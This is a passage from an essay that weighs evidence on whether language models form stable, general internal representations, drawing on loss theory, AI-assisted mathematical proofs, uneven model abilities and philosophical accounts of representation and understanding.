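Another way to generalise is to assume that models which predict text equally well must have learned much the same thing. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give a theoretical reason to doubt this. Training to predict text tries to minimise the loss

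$$\mathcal{L}(q) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log q(x)$$

where *p(x)* is how often a text *x* occurs and *q(x)* is the probability that the model gives it. If a text never occurs, *p(x)* is zero and the text adds nothing to the loss. The loss therefore does not constrain how a model continues a prompt that never occurs in the data.

They demonstrated this with small transformers trained on strings such as "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb". These strings follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" already breaks the second rule, but a model can still follow the first by adding two b's. After ordinary training, the models followed the first rule in 43.7% of such cases on average, compared with none before training. The researchers then added helpful examples to one model's training and misleading ones to another's. Both reached the same minimal loss as the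 ordinary models, but they differed widely in how often they followed the first rule.

Real training data contains almost every kind of text at least occasionally, so very rare prompts are the more relevant case. Suppose one text in a billion requires a certain skill, and a model without that skill gives the right continuation a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.9. Its average loss rises by log(900) divided by a billion, or about 0.000000007, which is too little to notice. For one artificial kind of data, Reizinger and colleagues prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to the correct distribution and still fail to learn from examples in its prompt.

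This supports the claim that training does not guarantee good representations. But it also counts against a common sceptical inference, because the lack of a representation in one model is little evidence that another model with the same loss lacks it too. The theory shows which models are possible, not which ones training usually produces. The loss did not favour following the first rule on broken prompts, yet the small transformers followed it over two-fifths of the time. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive biases. The theory also covers only training to predict text, whereas developers now train models further for other things, including correct reasoning.

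### Results that were not in the training data

When a model solves an open problem in mathematics, it is unlikely to have memorised the solution, because nobody had solved the problem before.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day.

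The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis was joint work between Claude and human experts. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites reports that the proof took months of expert guidance and draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

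A result from the previous month is cleaner evidence about what a model can do alone. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ attempts, and many results in computer science relied on the assumption that the time needed must grow exponentially with *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) presents a method whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially, and reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

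If a sceptic discounted the 3-SAT result because it only arranged familiar steps in a new way, very few human proofs would count as generalisable inference either. If the result does count, the three premises can't all be true of the model that found it. Either the model had stable representations that it could use for a new task, so the claim that language models never learn them is false, or it managed without them, so the first premise is false. The interpretability studies examined other models, so we can't tell from them which is the case.

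The results also leave open how much the model's internal representations contributed, because written reasoning may have helped. Millière and Buckner note that such reasoning lets a model solve problems with many dependent steps that it could not solve in a single pass. It also gets around transformers' difficulty in combining facts internally. A written definition stays the same each time the model rereads it, so some of the stability that the first premise requires may come from the text.

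Search and checking can also make a system very reliable even when the model inside it is usually wrong. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and a model suggests the right next step only 1% of the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof in one attempt is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. But if a checker rejects every wrong suggestion and the model gets up to 1,000 tries at each step, it completes the proof 99.6% of the time.

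This calculation overstates the power of search, because a proof checker confirms only that a step is valid, not that it helps complete the proof. With 20 valid options at each of 50 steps, there are about 10⁶⁵ possible paths. No computer could try them all, so the model must be good at picking promising steps, even in a problem that nobody has solved. That ability could come from general representations or from a very large stock of heuristics. The model's written reasoning may not show which, because Millière and Buckner report that the validity of such reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right.

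Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they write about its effect on society, not its internal representations. A sceptic can still cite this gap. A computer can check a proof, but nothing comparable can check a business strategy or a historical interpretation, so search cannot reliably remove the model's mistakes in those cases.

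This is probably the sceptic's best reply, but a sceptic who makes it can no longer claim that language models never make such inferences, only that they often fail to do so on open-ended tasks. Even that weaker claim needs more support, because the gap might come from training rather than from representations. Developers can give a model almost unlimited practice on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

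### Uneven abilities

Melanie Mitchell bases her scepticism on a different kind of gap. She argued in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) that current systems perform extremely well on some problems and fail surprisingly on similar ones. Researchers at Apple, for example, added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, whatever the size of the kiwis. Such details made every model they tested perform substantially worse.

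Mitchell concludes that if these systems have world models, those models "are not like ours". She wrote this before the autumn's mathematical results, but they don't refute it. She already accepted that AI had helped to solve long-standing problems, and a system that can do that and still miscount kiwis has uneven abilities.

*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* had suggested a cause. People have limited memory and processing speed, which may force them to form compact, general models of the world. Language models can store enormous numbers of specific rules, so they are under less pressure to form such models. Some experiments on small networks fit this idea. The network that learned to add by rotation needed a penalty on large weights to do so, and small transformers were more likely to learn an abstract word pattern when the vocabulary was too varied to memorise easily.

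But "not like ours" is a weaker claim than the second premise. The network that adds two numbers by rotating points around five circles has a general method for its task, even though few people would add that way. A language model's representations could be equally strange and still be stable, used in the computation and available for new tasks.

Errors are also uncertain evidence about a model's internal representations. Yetman gives the example of Maha, who has to collect her children from school after work but has never driven there from her starting point. She might get there by using a map, trying every road, or following a rule such as taking every second right turn. She might also have a good map and still fail because the roads are closed. Similarly, errors on the kiwi problem might show that a model can't represent the situation, or only that it treats every number in a word problem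 as relevant, as it usually is in school exercises. Successes are uncertain evidence too, so the 3-SAT algorithm alone can't show what representations the model used.

Millière and Buckner describe a way to investigate errors more directly. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers can use a probe to check whether the model's activity represents the subject as plural, then change the activity to represent a singular subject and see whether the verb changes. If the verb changes, the model had a working representation with the wrong content. A similar test could help show whether the model in the kiwi case doesn't represent relevance at all or represents it but applies it wrongly.

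### What the philosophers are willing to grant

Yetman argues that language models have representations in at least some cases. On this account, an internal state represents something if the state carries information about that thing, the system can use the information to produce behaviour that persists under small changes in conditions, and the state helps cause that behaviour.

The main alternative Yetman considers is a giant look-up table. The evidence against it includes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022). They gave a language model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, then tested it on a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among the model's top three guesses 34% of the time. When they rotated all the codes, so that every pair was unfamiliar but the relations between colours stayed the same, the model scored 36%. With randomly shuffled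 pairs, it scored 13%. A table of memorised pairs can't easily explain these results, but by Yetman's standard they are behavioural evidence and can't prove that the model had a representation.

Many mechanisms fall between a look-up table and a general model. Yetman discusses BERT, which tended to classify a sentence as implying any other sentence made from its words. This heuristic works for "the tall man slept" and "the man slept", but not for "the doctor paid the actor" and "the actor paid the doctor". Whether such a heuristic supports robust behaviour depends on the conditions in which we expect it to work. Yetman's account also does not require a representation to be available for new tasks. A sceptic can therefore agree that language models have representations in Yetman's sense and still deny that they have the kind the first premise requires.

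Beckmann and Queloz set out three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects many descriptions of one thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, through a single feature. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it represents facts about the world and tracks changes in them. It has principled understanding if it replaces memorised cases with a compact procedure that generates them. Their evidence for the first level includes findings from a large commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. But their main example of tracking changes is the Othello network, and their main example of principled understanding is the one-layer network that adds on a clock. The third premise is therefore a problem for them too, and they warn against reading too much into the Othello case. They also cite circuits in larger models, but these often combine general methods with narrower rules.

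They also distinguish principles a model learned in training from principles it works out while solving a new problem, and they consider current models weaker at the second. The 3-SAT result suggests that at least one model could do this in 2026, though perhaps only with extensive written reasoning.

Merullo and colleagues (2025) looked for a mixture of general and shallow mechanisms across a whole model by asking how much small changes to the weights would raise the average loss. A change that raises the loss by 0.1 on every input raises the average by 0.1, while a change that raises the loss by 1 on one input in a thousand raises the average by only 0.001. This method therefore distinguishes weights used on many inputs from weights used on only a few. Removing the weights used on only a few inputs suppressed word-for-word recitation and the recall of facts, but mostly preserved logical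 reasoning and the ability to answer questions from a supplied text.

A model that has a general mechanism may still answer according to a shallow one. Beckmann and Queloz describe research that found a circuit that follows the logical form of syllogisms. But the model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" and "institutions" than one about apples being fruit, because other mechanisms responded to how plausible the statements were. Millière and Buckner point out that people make similar mistakes, and we don't usually conclude that people can't reason.

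Millière and Buckner think the answer depends partly on what "world model" and "reasoning" mean. In a weak sense, a world model only has to mirror the structure of a domain and guide behaviour, and the Othello network has one. In stronger senses, it must also be coherent as a whole, or let the system simulate possible futures before it acts, and they find no evidence that the Othello network plans ahead in this way. They think the case that language models reason is weak if reasoning requires accepting a conclusion because one takes the premises to support it. If reasoning only requires general procedures that work on structured representations, there is increasing evidence that transformers can do it "in principle, if not in practice".
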